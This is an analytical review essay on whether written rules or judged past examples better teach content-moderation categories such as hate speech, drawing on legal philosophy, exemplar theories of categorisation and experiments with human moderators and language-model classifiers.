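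The effect also appeared in an experiment on moral judgment, in which 84 students decided whether to approve 240 short research proposals. For some students, the share of clearly unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4 percent. These students began to reject more of the ambiguous proposals, such as one to give people a plant that causes itching and present it as a remedy for itching.

Moderators might similarly start to treat ordinary rudeness as harassment after their forum drives out the users who post slurs. But none of the experiments involved hate speech, and the participants were students who each took part in one short study. Rarity can also have the opposite effect. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) point out that in visual search, where people look for a target among other items, they usually become less willing to call an ambiguous item a target when targets are rare. A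 moderator looking for one threat among thousands of harmless posts may likewise become less willing to call an ambiguous post a threat.

This kind of change affects examples as much as rules. A rule against harassment can keep the same wording while moderators apply it to milder and milder comments. *The Bureaucratization of the Internet* (2026), a history of subreddit rules from 2011 to 2023, found that the largest group of subreddits adopted a norm against harassment early and rarely departed from it. Their moderators may still have changed which kinds of comments they removed.

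Judged examples preserve old verdicts, but those verdicts may reflect the mix of posts that annotators were seeing at the time. The students in the first experiment had judged 200 dots before the mix changed, but their standard still shifted. Examples might work better if people could look back at them. For instance, a forum could show its moderators the same borderline comments and verdicts every month. Levari and colleagues did not test this, and repeating old verdicts would also preserve those that the community had good reason to abandon.

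### No rule, or a different rule for each community?

Variation between communities shows only that one written rule won't suit them all. Some people conclude from it that no written rule can work, but speed limits also vary between countries, and each one is easy to write down. Korre and colleagues' comparison of a borrowed definition with the laws of Syria, Jordan and Israel supports choosing definitions locally, not giving up on them.

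Researchers could test whether local rules would be enough by writing the best rule they can for one community and asking outsiders to apply it to new posts. They would then compare the outsiders' verdicts with those of members who judged the same posts independently.

| Do members agree with each other? | Do outsiders with the rule agree with members? | What this would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The community needs its own rule |
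| Yes | No, even after several rewrites | The standard may be impossible to write down |
| No | Not consistently | There is no shared standard to convey |

If a community's members disagree, examples can't convey a shared standard either. A platform could still impose a detailed rule and get consistent labels, as Röttger and colleagues did, but the labels would reflect the platform's standard rather than the community's.

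The existing evidence covers only parts of this test. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that moderators of individual subreddits are fairly consistent, since a model trained on their past removals can predict other removals well. Kim and colleagues also tested a method that uses only the average score of a comment's three-word fragments, and it reached 0.83. Much of what predicts a removal can therefore be listed explicitly, although nobody could moderate by memorising thousands of phrase scores. The countries in CREHate and the groups in *IYKYK* look more like communities without a shared standard, but the annotators may have disagreed partly because they lacked context. None of these studies gave outsiders a rule carefully written to teach them one community's standard.

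Under local rules, someone would also have to decide which community's rule applies when a post travels between communities, and better wording can't solve that problem. If a Singaporean posts the comment about Malays on a page with many British readers, one country's majority label in CREHate supports keeping it and the other's supports removing it.

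## How judged examples can teach a category

A regular user of r/politics who becomes a moderator may know very well what "Be civil" means there and still struggle to explain it to an outsider. The argument for teaching with examples is that competent judges can recognise members of a category they cannot define, and they learned to do so largely from particular cases. Cases can therefore pass on something that a definition leaves out.

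### Recognising what one cannot define

The most famous claim to recognize a category without defining it comes from a 1964 US Supreme Court case. Ohio had prosecuted Nico Jacobellis for showing *Les Amants*, a French film by Louis Malle, and the Court ruled that the film was not obscene, as MTSU's *Jacobellis v. Ohio* describes. In *Jacobellis v. Ohio*, Justice Potter Stewart wrote that only hard-core pornography could be criminal and that the Court had been trying to define "what may be indefinable". He declined to define hard-core pornography and doubted that he could ever do so intelligibly, but he added "I know it when I see it" and said that this film was not hard-core pornography.

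Stewart's remark is better evidence that he was confident than that he was right. Three of the nine justices would have upheld the conviction, and the six who overturned it could not agree on a single opinion. The remark also didn't help cinema managers choose which films to show. If Stewart had published his verdicts on 50 films, a manager could have compared a new film with those. The argument for examples depends on turning private recognition into a set of cases that other people can use.

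A judge who cannot define a category today may be able to define it later. Dissenting in *Ginzburg v. United States* (1966), Stewart borrowed a written description of hard-core pornography from a government brief. Most native English speakers know that "a red big car" sounds wrong but can't say why, yet linguists have written down the usual order of adjectives. People can evidently use a category without a definition, but that doesn't show that nobody could write one.

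Judges also learn from more than verdicts. Hart imagined an observer who watches traffic at a junction without considering how the drivers see the lights, and who can soon predict that cars will stop at red. Slattery (1998), in *Three Concepts of Law*, doubts that this method works for anything much more complicated. He imagines an anthropologist who records only what people in a village do and how others react. Marc offers Jeanette a drink and she declines. She may be rebuking his manners, objecting to alcohol or flirting, or she may just have had enough. The anthropologist can't tell which without some understanding of the villagers' norms. An outsider could have the same trouble with a list of removed comments.

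### Teaching by precept and by example

In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law*, Hart compares two ways a father might teach his son to take off his hat in church. One father tells his son that every man and boy must take off his hat on entering a church. The other takes off his own hat and says that this is the right way to behave. Hart likens the spoken rule to legislation and the demonstration to precedent. The spoken rule identifies the features that matter, so the boy only has to recognise hats and churches, whereas a boy who watches the demonstration has to guess which parts of it to copy.

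Hart warns that an example can leave doubt even about things the teacher had clearly decided. The father may be certain that it makes no difference which hand he uses, but the boy can't tell this from the demonstration alone. Hart thinks the boy narrows the possibilities with common sense, his knowledge of what adults consider important, and his understanding of what going to church is about.

A teacher can also narrow them by choosing examples carefully. If the father uses his left hand one week and his right hand the next, the boy can work out that the hand doesn't matter. Similarly, a teacher can show moderators two comments that differ in one detail and received opposite verdicts. But anyone who chooses such pairs already has an idea of which details matter.

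Hart also argues that rules and examples differ less than the story suggests. When it is unclear whether a rule applies, the person applying it has to ask whether the new case is enough like the clear ones in relevant ways. Someone deciding whether an electric toy car is a "vehicle" compares it with an ordinary car. The rule then works much like a precedent, although its wording more firmly limits which features count. This is a good argument for giving moderators examples of borderline cases, where a rule's wording helps least. It does not justify abandoning rules, and Hart says that general rules, standards and principles must be the main way to control conduct in any large group.

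### How people classify by similarity

Psychologists have two main kinds of theory about how people use similarity to classify things. According to prototype theories, people store one ideal member of each category, often an average of the members they have seen. According to exemplar theories, people store the individual members. *The generalized context model* (2012) describes the best-known exemplar theory, which Robert Nosofsky proposed in 1986. On this theory, someone's concept of a bird consists of the particular birds they remember, and they classify a new animal by how much it resembles those birds.

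The theories differ most clearly about exceptions. *Recency is sufficient for reconciling categorisation and memory* (Hutchinson, Little and Osth, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which people sorted 14 nonsense words into two categories and learned after each answer whether they were right. The ideal member of one category might be "gafuzi" and the ideal member of the other "livamo". Most words resembled the ideal member of their own category, but "livazo" belonged with "gafuzi" even though it differs from "livamo" by only one letter. Someone who compared words only with the two ideal members would keep getting "livazo" wrong, while someone who remembered "livazo" itself could get it right.

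When every word appeared equally often, participants got better at the exceptions with practice. In another condition, each word appeared often at first and then less and less, and accuracy on the exceptions fell as the gaps between appearances grew. The original researchers thought people were switching from remembered examples to prototypes. Hutchinson and colleagues argue that people used examples throughout but gradually forgot them. They prefer this explanation mainly because it is simpler and agrees better with earlier findings, since a model that combines examples and prototypes fits the results equally well.

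A post that reclaims a slur is a similar exception. It may look almost the same as a hateful post, so an average of past removals would be a poor guide to it. If moderators forget exceptions as participants forgot "livazo", that is another reason to show them old verdicts regularly. However, nonsense words are much simpler than real posts, and nobody in the experiment disputed which category a word belonged to.

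### Calculating a verdict from examples

Exemplar theories give an exact formula for the chance that someone will put a new item into a category. It starts by measuring how far the new item *i* is from each stored example *j*:

distance = Σ *w*ₘ × |*x*ᵢₘ − *x*ⱼₘ|

Here *x*ᵢₘ is the new item's value on feature *m*, and *w*ₘ is the weight, or attention, that the person gives to that feature. The weights add up to 1. The formula then converts distance into similarity:

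similarity = exp(−*c* × distance)

An identical example has a similarity of 1, and similarity falls towards 0 with distance, at a rate set by the number *c*. As *Tracking prototype and exemplar representations in the brain across learning* explains, this curve gives the closest examples extra influence, but several fairly close ones can still outweigh a single closer one. The chance of a label is the share of the total similarity that comes from examples with that label.

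Suppose a moderator looks for two features in a post, a slur and a hostile aim. The moderator remembers one removed post that had both features, coded as (1,1), and one kept post that had neither, coded as (0,0). A new post contains a slur but has no hostile aim, so it is (1,0). The moderator gives the slur a weight of 0.8 and the hostile aim a weight of 0.2, and *c* is 2.

| Remembered post | Verdict | Distance from the new post | Similarity |
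|---|---|---:|---:|
| (1,1) | Removed | 0.2 | exp(−0.4) = 0.67 |
| (0,0) | Kept | 0.8 | exp(−1.6) = 0.20 |

The chance of removal is 0.67 / (0.67 + 0.20), or about 0.77. It would be 0.5 if *c* were 0, because both remembered posts would count equally, and close to 1 if *c* were 10, because the removed post would count for far more than the other.

A 77 percent chance of removal is a bad result if the new post is the drag performer's caption. But if the moderator also remembers a post that the forum kept because it quoted a slur to condemn it, and that post was also (1,0), its similarity to the new post is 1. The chance of removal then falls to 0.67 / (0.67 + 0.20 + 1), or about 36 percent. This one judged example acts as an exception that nobody had to write, but only if the moderator can recognise a hostile aim.

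The result also depends on the weights, and swapping them would make the moderator more likely to keep the post even without the extra example. The formula doesn't supply the weights. Hutchinson and colleagues, for example, estimated them from participants' answers.

### Similarity needs background knowledge

Gregory Murphy and Douglas Medin based an influential objection on this in *The Role of Theories in Conceptual Coherence* (1985). Any two things are alike in countless ways. Plums and lawnmowers both weigh less than a tonne and are found on Earth. To call two things similar, we have to decide which features matter, and Murphy and Medin pointed out that this varies with the context and the task. They argued that people rely on background theories about how the world works. Once we know why some things belong together, we notice what they have in common, so similarity may be a result of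 the category as much as its basis.

Background knowledge also lets people classify things that resemble none of their stored examples. In one of Murphy and Medin's cases, a guest at a party jumps into a swimming pool fully clothed, and we conclude he is drunk. We don't need to have seen a drunk person do this, because we know alcohol impairs judgment. Similarly, suppose a man replies to a woman's comment with a photograph of her front door. The picture looks more like a property advertisement than like earlier threats, but a moderator who understands how people frighten each other will see it as a threat.

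Medin later helped develop a partial reply. Medin, Goldstone and Gentner (1993), in *Respects for similarity*, argue that comparing two things helps determine which features people consider. If a moderator sees the photograph next to an earlier message that said "I know where you live", the resemblance may be obvious. Examples can therefore help in a way the formula misses, since the formula lists the features before any comparison begins. The reply is only partial because someone still has to choose the right examples to compare.

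Murphy and Medin's objection is strong against the idea that a learner could acquire a category such as harassment from labelled posts alone, but weak against the idea that examples can teach people who already know a lot about insults, threats and the groups involved. Hart's boy relies on background knowledge too when he ignores which hand his father uses.

### Three ways to give a model examples

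A language model also has background knowledge from the huge amount of text it was trained on. Developers can add judged examples to this knowledge in three ways, which change different parts of the system.

| Method | What the model receives | What changes | How to correct a bad verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Labelled posts during extra training | The model's parameters | Retrain the model |
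| Examples in the prompt | The same few labelled posts with each request | The model's temporary calculations | Edit the prompt |
| Retrieval | The past cases most similar to the new post | The model's temporary calculations | Edit the stored cases |

In fine-tuning, the model predicts a label for a post, and the training program compares the prediction with the human verdict. The program then adjusts the model's parameters slightly to make that verdict more likely next time, and repeats this over many posts. The finished model doesn't look up those posts when it labels a new one. Their influence is spread across its parameters, so a developer can't just delete a wrong verdict from the model.

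Examples in the prompt affect the model's answer without changing its parameters. As the model processes the new post, its attention mechanism draws on the earlier examples, which changes the values it computes before answering. The effect lasts only as long as the examples remain in the prompt. A moderator can therefore change a verdict immediately by editing the examples, but has to choose a small set that will suit every post.

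Retrieval avoids that choice by selecting different examples for each post. In Chen and Zhang's system, an embedding model converts every past case into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. When a new post arrives, the system finds the past cases whose numbers are closest to the post's. The person or model deciding the case then marks each of these as a precedent or as one that doesn't apply. In the first version of the system, the final verdict is the one that most of the chosen precedents received.

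The search for similar cases faces the problem that Murphy and Medin described. Chen and Zhang note that two cases may be close because they mention the same names or places, which have nothing to do with the verdict. They suggest letting users supply contrasting examples that differ in one important respect, so that the system can compare cases in that respect. The decision-maker can also be asked to reject irrelevant cases. In the later version, Chen and Zhang retrieve 15 past cases and ask the language model, separately for each one, only whether it is similar enough to the new case. The system works out the verdict from those answers.

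How a model receives examples can also affect what it learns from them. *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems* (2021) describes a way to test whether a learner is using a rule or going by resemblance. Suppose the learner sees a red square labelled "dax", and a blue circle and a blue square with a different label. It must then label a red circle. A learner looking for a rule will notice that squares can have either label, conclude that colour decides, and answer "dax". A learner that weighs both features equally and goes by resemblance will be undecided, because the red circle shares its colour with the red square and its shape with the blue circle.

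*Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs in weights* (2022) applied such a test to small transformers, the kind of neural network behind most language models. The models answered as if they had found the rule when they had learned the labels in training. If the examples were in the prompt instead, they answered by resemblance to those examples, unless earlier training had required them to infer rules. But models trained on ordinary language often followed a rule even when the examples were in the prompt, and larger models did so more.

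Training does not reliably produce a rule either. *Case-Based or Rule-Based* (2024) argues that transformers tend to do arithmetic by relying on similar problems from their training. To fix this, the study put the rules of addition in the input and trained the model to recite and follow them step by step. Models trained this way on numbers of up to five digits could add numbers of up to 12 digits, and as few as 100 training examples were enough.

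Addition has a known rule, so it is clear which kind of learning is better. With hate speech, a model that goes by resemblance might handle a reclaimed slur correctly because it has seen a similar post. A model that looks for a rule might do better with an unfamiliar insult, or might settle on a crude rule such as "remove slurs". A developer who gives a model judged posts can't assume it has learned in either way, and needs to test it on cases where the two approaches would give different answers.

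### Supplementing rules or replacing them

Most researchers who recommend examples for AI systems want them to supplement written rules, because they think the two together convey a category better than rules alone. This is a weaker claim than the view that only examples suffice.

In the first version of their paper, from 2023, which is about "socially-constructed concepts", Chen and Zhang argue for examples partly because they give the decision-maker a narrower question. Someone applying a rule has to interpret an abstract word such as "toxic", which people interpret differently, while someone applying a precedent has to decide whether this case is like that one. Chen and Zhang say the precedents encode the criteria "implicitly". A user who objects to a verdict can also check which precedents led to it and argue that one of them doesn't apply.

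Chen and Zhang sometimes come close to the stronger view. One of their test cases is r/AmItheAsshole, a forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask who was in the wrong. They write that it can be nearly impossible to spell out comprehensive criteria that would reproduce the forum's verdicts. But both versions of their paper present case law as a complement to written rules. In the 2025 version, whose experiments mostly favoured past decisions over guidelines, they refer to "subjective or socially-established criteria" and write that rules and cases suit different challenges.

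Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Case Repositories*, propose building a collection of cases before an AI system has to deal with them. They demonstrated part of the process with requests for legal advice, starting from real questions such as one from the owner of a mobile game company that sells its users' data. In six workshops, 20 legal experts discussed what kind of answer an AI system should give and which facts would affect their opinion. For the game company, these included where it operated, whether children used its games, and what data its advertisers collected. A language model then wrote variations of the question, each changing one of these facts. The researchers planned to have members of the public judge which answers were appropriate.

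This process creates the contrasting examples that Hart's boy lacked. It also keeps the cases outside the model, so a community could use the same collection with a different model or edit it without retraining the model. Feng and colleagues say the collection complements the written principles that some developers use to train their models. According to the University of Washington's project page, high-level guidelines are not enough by themselves, but cases should "supplement, not replace" them. *PolicyCraft* (Kuo, Chen and colleagues, 2024) combines the two more closely by having communities discuss concrete cases to design their written policies.

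None of these researchers claims that only examples can convey a category. Stewart came closer when he doubted that he could ever define hard-core pornography, but he was talking about his own abilities and didn't propose teaching anyone with examples.

The legal workshops are also some evidence against the stronger view. The lawyers named many facts that affected their judgments, which they should have struggled to do if experts' knowledge were impossible to put into words. But a written rule would also have to say how much each fact should count and what to do when the facts point in different directions. The lawyers did not have to settle those questions, and might have found that much harder.

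## Experiments comparing written rules with judged examples

Judged examples worked much better than written rules in some experiments and about as well in others. The results depend heavily on what participants had to do with the examples and on who chose the answers that researchers treated as correct.

### Deciding by precedent

Chen and Zhang call judging new cases by past ones "case law grounding", and the 2025 version of their study reports large gains from using examples. In their system, a person or a language model picks the relevant precedents from 15 similar past posts, and the system adopts the most common verdict among those chosen. If two verdicts tie, it uses the verdict of the closest precedent. If no precedents were chosen, it uses the verdict of the closest of the 15 posts.

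One sample comment invited readers to join a chat group for a Roblox game. If a participant chose five similar comments as precedents and moderators had removed four of them, the verdict would be "remove", even if the participant saw nothing wrong with the comment.

Chen and Zhang compared this method with written rules in a study of 95 people in five groups. Thirty-five of them frequented one of three subreddits and decided whether to keep or remove comments from it. The other 60 rated the toxicity of posts from Kumar and colleagues' dataset on a scale from 1 to 5. All 60 had seen toxic content online, and Chen and Zhang split them into two groups by whether they had also been targets of it. Each participant judged ten posts with either rules or precedents. Chen and Zhang also tried both methods on a version of GPT-4. The table shows how many percentage points more accurate the answers were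 with precedents than with rules.

| Group | Gain for people | Gain for the model |
|---|---:|---:|
| Had seen toxic content but not been its target | 16.7 | 23.6 |
| Had seen toxic content and been its target | 19.1 | 20.8 |
| r/Coronavirus | 23.3 | 23.9 |
| r/Games | 16.0 | 32.9 |
| r/AmItheAsshole | 3.3 (not significant) | 10.6 (not significant) |

Chen and Zhang used archived web pages to check that the rules had not changed significantly over the period of the comments, which avoids one weakness of Kim and colleagues' test of subreddit rules. But the samples were small. The human result for r/Coronavirus comes from a single batch of ten comments. If three people used each method, as Chen and Zhang planned, a gain of 23.3 percentage points would be seven more correct answers out of 30.

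Chen and Zhang suggest that r/AmItheAsshole was an exception because its moderators are lenient. The moderators tend to leave ambiguous comments up, such as those on stories that may be invented, so precedents have less to clarify. The study had too few communities to test this guess.

### Binding precedents and optional examples

After choosing precedents, the human participants also gave their own verdict, which could differ from the one their precedents implied. In the four groups where precedents beat rules, these personal verdicts were not significantly more accurate than those of people who had read the rules, so the advantage appeared only when the precedents were binding. The pattern reversed on r/AmItheAsshole, where people's own verdicts after seeing past cases were 20 points more accurate than verdicts based on the rules.

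Chen and Zhang compared binding precedents and optional examples each with the rules, but not with each other. With so few participants, they could also have missed a moderate benefit from optional examples. The 2023 version of their work gives the actual scores from a separate experiment with 156 crowd workers, who did not have to belong to the communities whose standards they were applying. Some decided who was in the wrong in conflicts described on r/AmItheAsshole, and others decided whether to remove comments from various subreddits.

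| Source of the verdict | Accuracy on conflicts | Accuracy on comments |
|---|---:|---:|
| Worker who read the guidelines | 49.6% | 50.8% |
| Worker who saw past cases but could ignore them | 53.7% | 47.9% |
| Majority among the precedents that the worker chose | 59.2% | 61.7% |

Random guessing would have scored about 50 percent, so the guidelines gave these outsiders almost no help. Binding precedents helped more, although the gain on conflicts narrowly missed statistical significance. The test was unusually hard because Chen and Zhang chose 48 cases of each kind on which copying the verdicts from the most similar past cases was right at most half the time. The workers must therefore have contributed something by deciding which past cases were relevant.

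Binding precedents also made the workers more consistent. For comments, the median multi-annotator kappa rose from −0.11 with guidelines to 0.33 with precedents. But when Chen and Zhang measured agreement on which past cases counted as precedents, kappa was slightly below zero. Workers could reach the same verdict using different precedents because they were choosing from the same small pool of past decisions. This weakens the claim that precedents will explain a verdict to the user, since another worker might have removed the same comment by citing different cases.

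These results are some evidence against the view that examples teach people a category. Participants who had just read a series of relevant verdicts judged cases hardly better than those who had read the rules. They did better when they only had to say which cases were alike and a program counted the verdicts. That method may be enough for a platform, but it reproduces a community's decisions without requiring anyone to understand the standard behind them.

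### A near tie on Bluesky

ModerationBench, a test that Majumdar and colleagues published in September 2026, gives a much closer result. It contains 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky, many with images. A thousand are a random sample, and the rest include posts that Bluesky had moderated, along with similar posts that it had not. The researchers compared models given Bluesky's policy with models given past moderation decisions.

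Fewer than 3 percent of the random posts were unsafe, so a model that flagged nothing would be right about 97 percent of the time. Majumdar and colleagues therefore used the F1 score, which ignores harmless posts that a model correctly leaves alone. It combines precision, the share of flagged posts that are unsafe, with recall, the share of unsafe posts that the model flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

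The best model, a version of Google's Gemini 3.5, scored 0.60 on random posts with the full policy and 0.59 with examples. The published figures fit a sample with 24 unsafe posts, of which the model found 16 in both cases. It would have flagged 29 posts with the policy and 30 with examples, so the difference in score could come from wrongly flagging one more harmless post. Bluesky's own moderation scored 0.22 because it caught only about an eighth of the unsafe posts, though it flagged no harmless ones.

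Other models handled examples less well. The best open model, Gemma 4, scored 0.52 with the policy and 0.47 with examples, and the Qwen models also did worse with examples. Examples also made the models slower and more expensive to run, because each request had to include many past posts and their images. Gemma 4 ran about 6.5 times more slowly with examples. Running Gemini on the whole benchmark cost about $113 with examples and $41 with the policy, while running GPT-5.6 cost about $2,000 with examples and $63 with the policy.

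The full policy still left much open to dispute. One post said that punching Nazis should be as American as baseball and apple pie. Gemma 4 labelled it a threat because it promotes violence, while Qwen 3.5 labelled it safe because the policy allows provocative political opinion. Two of the researchers reviewed posts on which these models disagreed and chose the better verdict, both or neither. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was only 0.27, compared with 0.81 when the team labelled the benchmark. Some drop is inevitable on posts chosen because they divide models, but the policy did not settle these cases even for two of the benchmark's creators.

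### Typical examples or similar ones

Majumdar and colleagues tried three ways of choosing ten examples for each label. They picked posts at random, typical posts that were close to the average for the label, or the posts most similar to the one under review. The most similar posts led to the most false flags, even though they resemble the precedents that a judge would look for. Averaged across ten models, the models wrongly flagged 28.7 percent of harmless random posts with the most similar examples, 17.2 percent with random ones and 13.6 percent with typical ones.

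The mix of examples probably explains much of this. Models received ten posts for every unsafe label but only ten safe posts in all, and the safe ones came from organisations such as news outlets and universities. A harmless post with mild swearing would therefore appear with many similar posts that Bluesky had moderated and few similar harmless ones. More than 40 percent of the false alarms across all three methods were for rudeness. The open models also classified each post in three rounds, one for each family of labels, and a flag in any round was enough to mark it unsafe.

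Chen and Zhang's system retrieves the posts closest to a new comment, whether or not moderators allowed them, so participants would see if most of them had been allowed. The poor result on Bluesky is therefore weak evidence against using similar cases, but it is a good reason to include harmless cases that resemble violations.

Mazzoni and Failla (2026), in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, identify another way retrieved examples can affect a score. They tested two models that choose from a list of answers instead of writing a reply. The models had to name the rule a Reddit comment broke or choose "No rules broken". When a model had only precedents, its list shrank to the rules those precedents had broken, so it had fewer wrong answers to choose from.

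Half the comments in this test broke no rule, so a program that never flagged anything would have been right 50 percent of the time. Mazzoni and Failla therefore also measured how well each model recognised violations and, separately, acceptable comments. When they kept the list of answers the same, adding precedents to the rules generally helped one model, Jev. With the other model, Laya, adding precedents often changed the number of comments flagged without improving its ability to tell violations from acceptable comments.

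### Tens of thousands of verdicts

A prompt has room for only a limited number of past decisions, but a platform may have millions. In *CaseLaw*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a system for the Chinese social network Xiaohongshu that stores 40,000 judged posts. They tested it on posts that set men and women against each other, which the platform sorts into four levels of risk. The system finds the 16 stored posts closest to a new one and counts each that is similar enough as a vote for its own label. Stored posts with only implicit signs of risk must match more closely to count.

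Lu and colleagues report that this voting outperformed models with instructions alone, models with a few fixed examples, and fine-tuned models, both before and after the platform changed its policy. Staff can update the system by relabelling stored posts, without retraining a model or rewriting a prompt. However, the policy change in the test altered the labels of 10,000 of 50,000 posts. If the same share of the stored posts needed new labels, someone would have to revise 8,000 of them, presumably working from the new policy.

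The policy-reading model gpt-oss-safeguard can likewise perform worse than classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels, and OpenAI suggests developers may prefer such classifiers for complex risks. It recommends a policy-reading model when a harm is new or changing, when developers have too few labelled posts, or when a subject is too nuanced for a small classifier. This advice does not settle which to use when a risk is both complex and nuanced, which can easily happen. OpenAI published no figures for the comparison. Its statement dates from October 2025, so newer policy-reading models may have narrowed the gap.

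OpenAI internally uses both judged examples and written rules. Small, fast classifiers first find content in areas such as biology or self-harm, and a slower model then checks that content against the written policy.

### Who supplied the correct answers

The choice of reference labels can favour either rules or examples in an experiment that compares them. Suppose moderators have judged 100 test comments, and for ten of them they followed a habit that their written rules don't mention, such as removing comments that only say thanks. If the researchers use the moderators' verdicts as the reference labels, someone who applied the rules perfectly would score 90, while someone with good precedents could score 100. If the researchers treat the written rules as correct instead, the person following the rules would score 100 and the person following precedents might score 90.

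In both of Chen and Zhang's experiments, the precedents and the reference labels come from the same body of past judgments, so any unwritten habit of the moderators favors precedents over rules. This scoring is reasonable for a system meant to predict the moderators' decisions, but it is a poor test of who applies the published rules correctly, because it counts the moderators' mistakes as right answers.

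The comparison using toxicity ratings in the 2025 experiment is biased further towards precedents. The correct rating was each group's average, rounded to a whole number, and the precedents showed that group's earlier ratings. But both groups received the same list of rules, which described content that people commonly find toxic. A shared list could not show participants where the groups differ, whereas 15 rated posts might. A fairer test would have given each group rules based on its own past ratings.

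The design of ModerationBench favours written rules. Majumdar and colleagues labelled the posts strictly by Bluesky's published definitions, and wrote extra decision rules after a pilot with 100 posts. The examples they gave the models were Bluesky's own past decisions, which followed a somewhat different standard. In a separate sample of posts that Bluesky had moderated, the researchers considered only 84 percent unsafe. If the examples were similar, about one in six contradicted the standard the researchers used to score the models.

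The models in the example condition also received a short definition of each label, so their score of 0.59 reflects both definitions and examples. The definitions make the tie weaker evidence for examples, but the conflicting labels make it stronger evidence, and nobody knows which effect is larger. Majumdar and colleagues could learn more by rescoring both methods against Bluesky's own decisions on posts the models had not seen.

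### Adding detail to a definition

A written rule might perform worse than examples only because it is too short. Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher (2025), in *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, tested this by starting with a basic definition and adding interchangeable clauses, such as a list of protected characteristics, a description of coded language, or an exception for attacks on someone's ideas. Three small language models then used the definitions to label 3,901 texts from each of three datasets.

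More detailed definitions helped some models and not others. Flan-T5 gained about 1 to 4 points out of 100 from the best definition for each dataset. On two datasets, Llama 3 did best with no definition. On HateCheck, a collection of artificial test sentences, it scored 84.8 without a definition and at most 80.1 with one of the new ones. Melis and colleagues suspect that HateCheck was in Llama's training data, in which case the score without a definition is weak evidence of how well Llama recognizes hate speech.

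Individual clauses often had the intended effect. When the definition included a clause saying that some offensive statements are not hate speech, Mistral's error rate on harmless sentences that look hateful fell from 35 to 23 percent. But the model missed more hate speech that was disguised, for example by altered spelling. A forum that adds an exception to its own rule likewise flags fewer harmless posts by mistake but misses more harmful ones.

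Melis and colleagues also tried the definition that each dataset's creators had used. In the first round of tests, it gave the best score in only one of nine combinations of model and dataset. If people can use a definition to build a dataset but the same definition doesn't help a model label it, a poor score may reflect how the model processes instructions more than any flaw in the definition.

Newer and larger models seem to make better use of detail. All the general-purpose models that Majumdar and colleagues tested did better on random posts when given detailed rules in addition to brief descriptions of the labels. The rules roughly halved how often the models flagged posts, which reduced false alarms. But a safety model that Meta trained on a fixed list of harms followed Bluesky's policy poorly even when given the full text.

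### Building a personal filter

In *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers*, Wang, Yurechko and colleagues (2024) asked 37 people without programming experience to imagine running a YouTube channel whose videos on gun control had attracted many comments. Only the person a filter is for can say what it should remove, so each participant first labelled 100 comments "keep" or "remove". They then had 15 minutes with each of three tools to build a filter that would make the same choices on those comments.

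With one tool, participants labelled further comments to train a simple classifier. With another, they wrote rules that matched lists of words and phrases. With the third, they described unwanted comments in ordinary language and GPT-4 applied the description. The filters based on descriptions had the highest average F1 score, 0.141 above labelling and 0.105 above keyword rules. Overall accuracy was about the same for all three tools, because the description filters caught more unwanted comments but also removed more that people wanted to keep.

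The test arguably favoured labelling, since participants' own labels also served as the correct answers. Prompts still performed better, reaching 95 percent of their best F1 score within five minutes on average. However, each method ran on a different kind of model. GPT-4 had already learned a great deal about insults and threats in training, while the simple classifier started with much less information. The result is therefore better evidence about which tool to give people in 2024 than about whether descriptions convey more than examples.

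Participants didn't clearly prefer the tool that performed best. Wang and colleagues found that labelling seemed easiest to people who recognised unwanted comments but had not worked out what they objected to. Writing a prompt forced them to put a feeling into words, test the result and try again. People who already had a clear general preference were frustrated by having to express it through dozens of individual labels. They also had trouble when no comments of the relevant kind came up.

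The prompts soon stopped improving. One participant couldn't get GPT-4 to distinguish real threats from comments that only used words such as "shoot", and GPT-4 removed another participant's comment "Jessica is the best" for no obvious reason. Many participants responded by pasting judged comments into their prompts, which the tool encouraged, so the winning method was often a mixture of description and examples. Even adding examples didn't always work. In one case, GPT-4 kept a comment that the prompt gave as an example of what to remove.

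### Do only examples suffice?

These experiments are good evidence that judged examples can be enough to reproduce a community's verdicts. OpenAI says that a conventional classifier, which is not given a written policy, can outperform a model that is. But people labelled the classifier's training examples under written policies, so the labels partly reflected those rules. To show that only examples suffice, researchers would also have to show that written rules fail no matter how well people write them.

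None of the studies gave rules that kind of chance. Chen and Zhang used guidelines that subreddits had posted for their members, and nobody revised them after seeing which comments participants got wrong. Melis and colleagues tested definitions a few sentences long on small models. Wang's participants had 15 minutes. Where rules did worse, the result shows that those particular rules were inadequate. Chen and Zhang's scoring also gave precedents an advantage.

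Gemini did as well with a written policy and no judged posts as it did with examples. The strongest claim also implies that it should have done badly in that condition. A defender of the claim can fairly reply that Majumdar and colleagues had used written definitions to decide the correct answers, so the policy only had to convey a category that already came from definitions. That reply is weaker against the personal filters, because participants labelled their 100 comments by their own preferences before they wrote any description. But many of their prompts included examples, and the study doesn't report results separately for the prompts without them.

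The models understood the written policies only because their training had exposed them to many insults and threats, along with people's reactions to them. They brought the same background to the judged examples. A defender of judged examples could count this background as learning from examples, but by that standard nobody has ever understood a definition without examples, and the claim no longer helps anyone decide whether to give a moderator rules or past cases.

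## Whether learning from examples presupposes a rule

People need some experience of insults and threats before they can apply a written rule about them. Critics of judged examples argue that examples also depend on rules, because nobody can use old verdicts to reach a new one without some rule about what carries over. If they are right, a set of examples only postpones the work of defining hate speech. But "rule" can mean an instruction that someone consults or just a regularity in what they do, and much of the argument depends on which meaning is intended.

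### Any set of verdicts fits many rules

Suppose a forum's moderators record four yes-or-no features of each post: whether it shows contempt for a group, whether it calls for the group's exclusion, whether the hostile words are a quotation, and whether the author belongs to the group. These features can combine in 16 ways. A rule assigns "keep" or "remove" to each combination, so there are 2¹⁶, or 65,536, possible rules. After the moderators have judged 10 combinations, 2⁶, or 64, rules still fit every verdict. For any combination they have not judged, 32 of those rules would remove the post and 32 would keep it. Even after 15 verdicts, two rules still fit, one that would remove posts with the last combination and one that would keep them.

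The verdicts alone therefore give no guidance about a new combination. The moderators would dismiss many of the 64 rules as silly, but they could not use the verdicts to justify this, because those rules fit every verdict.

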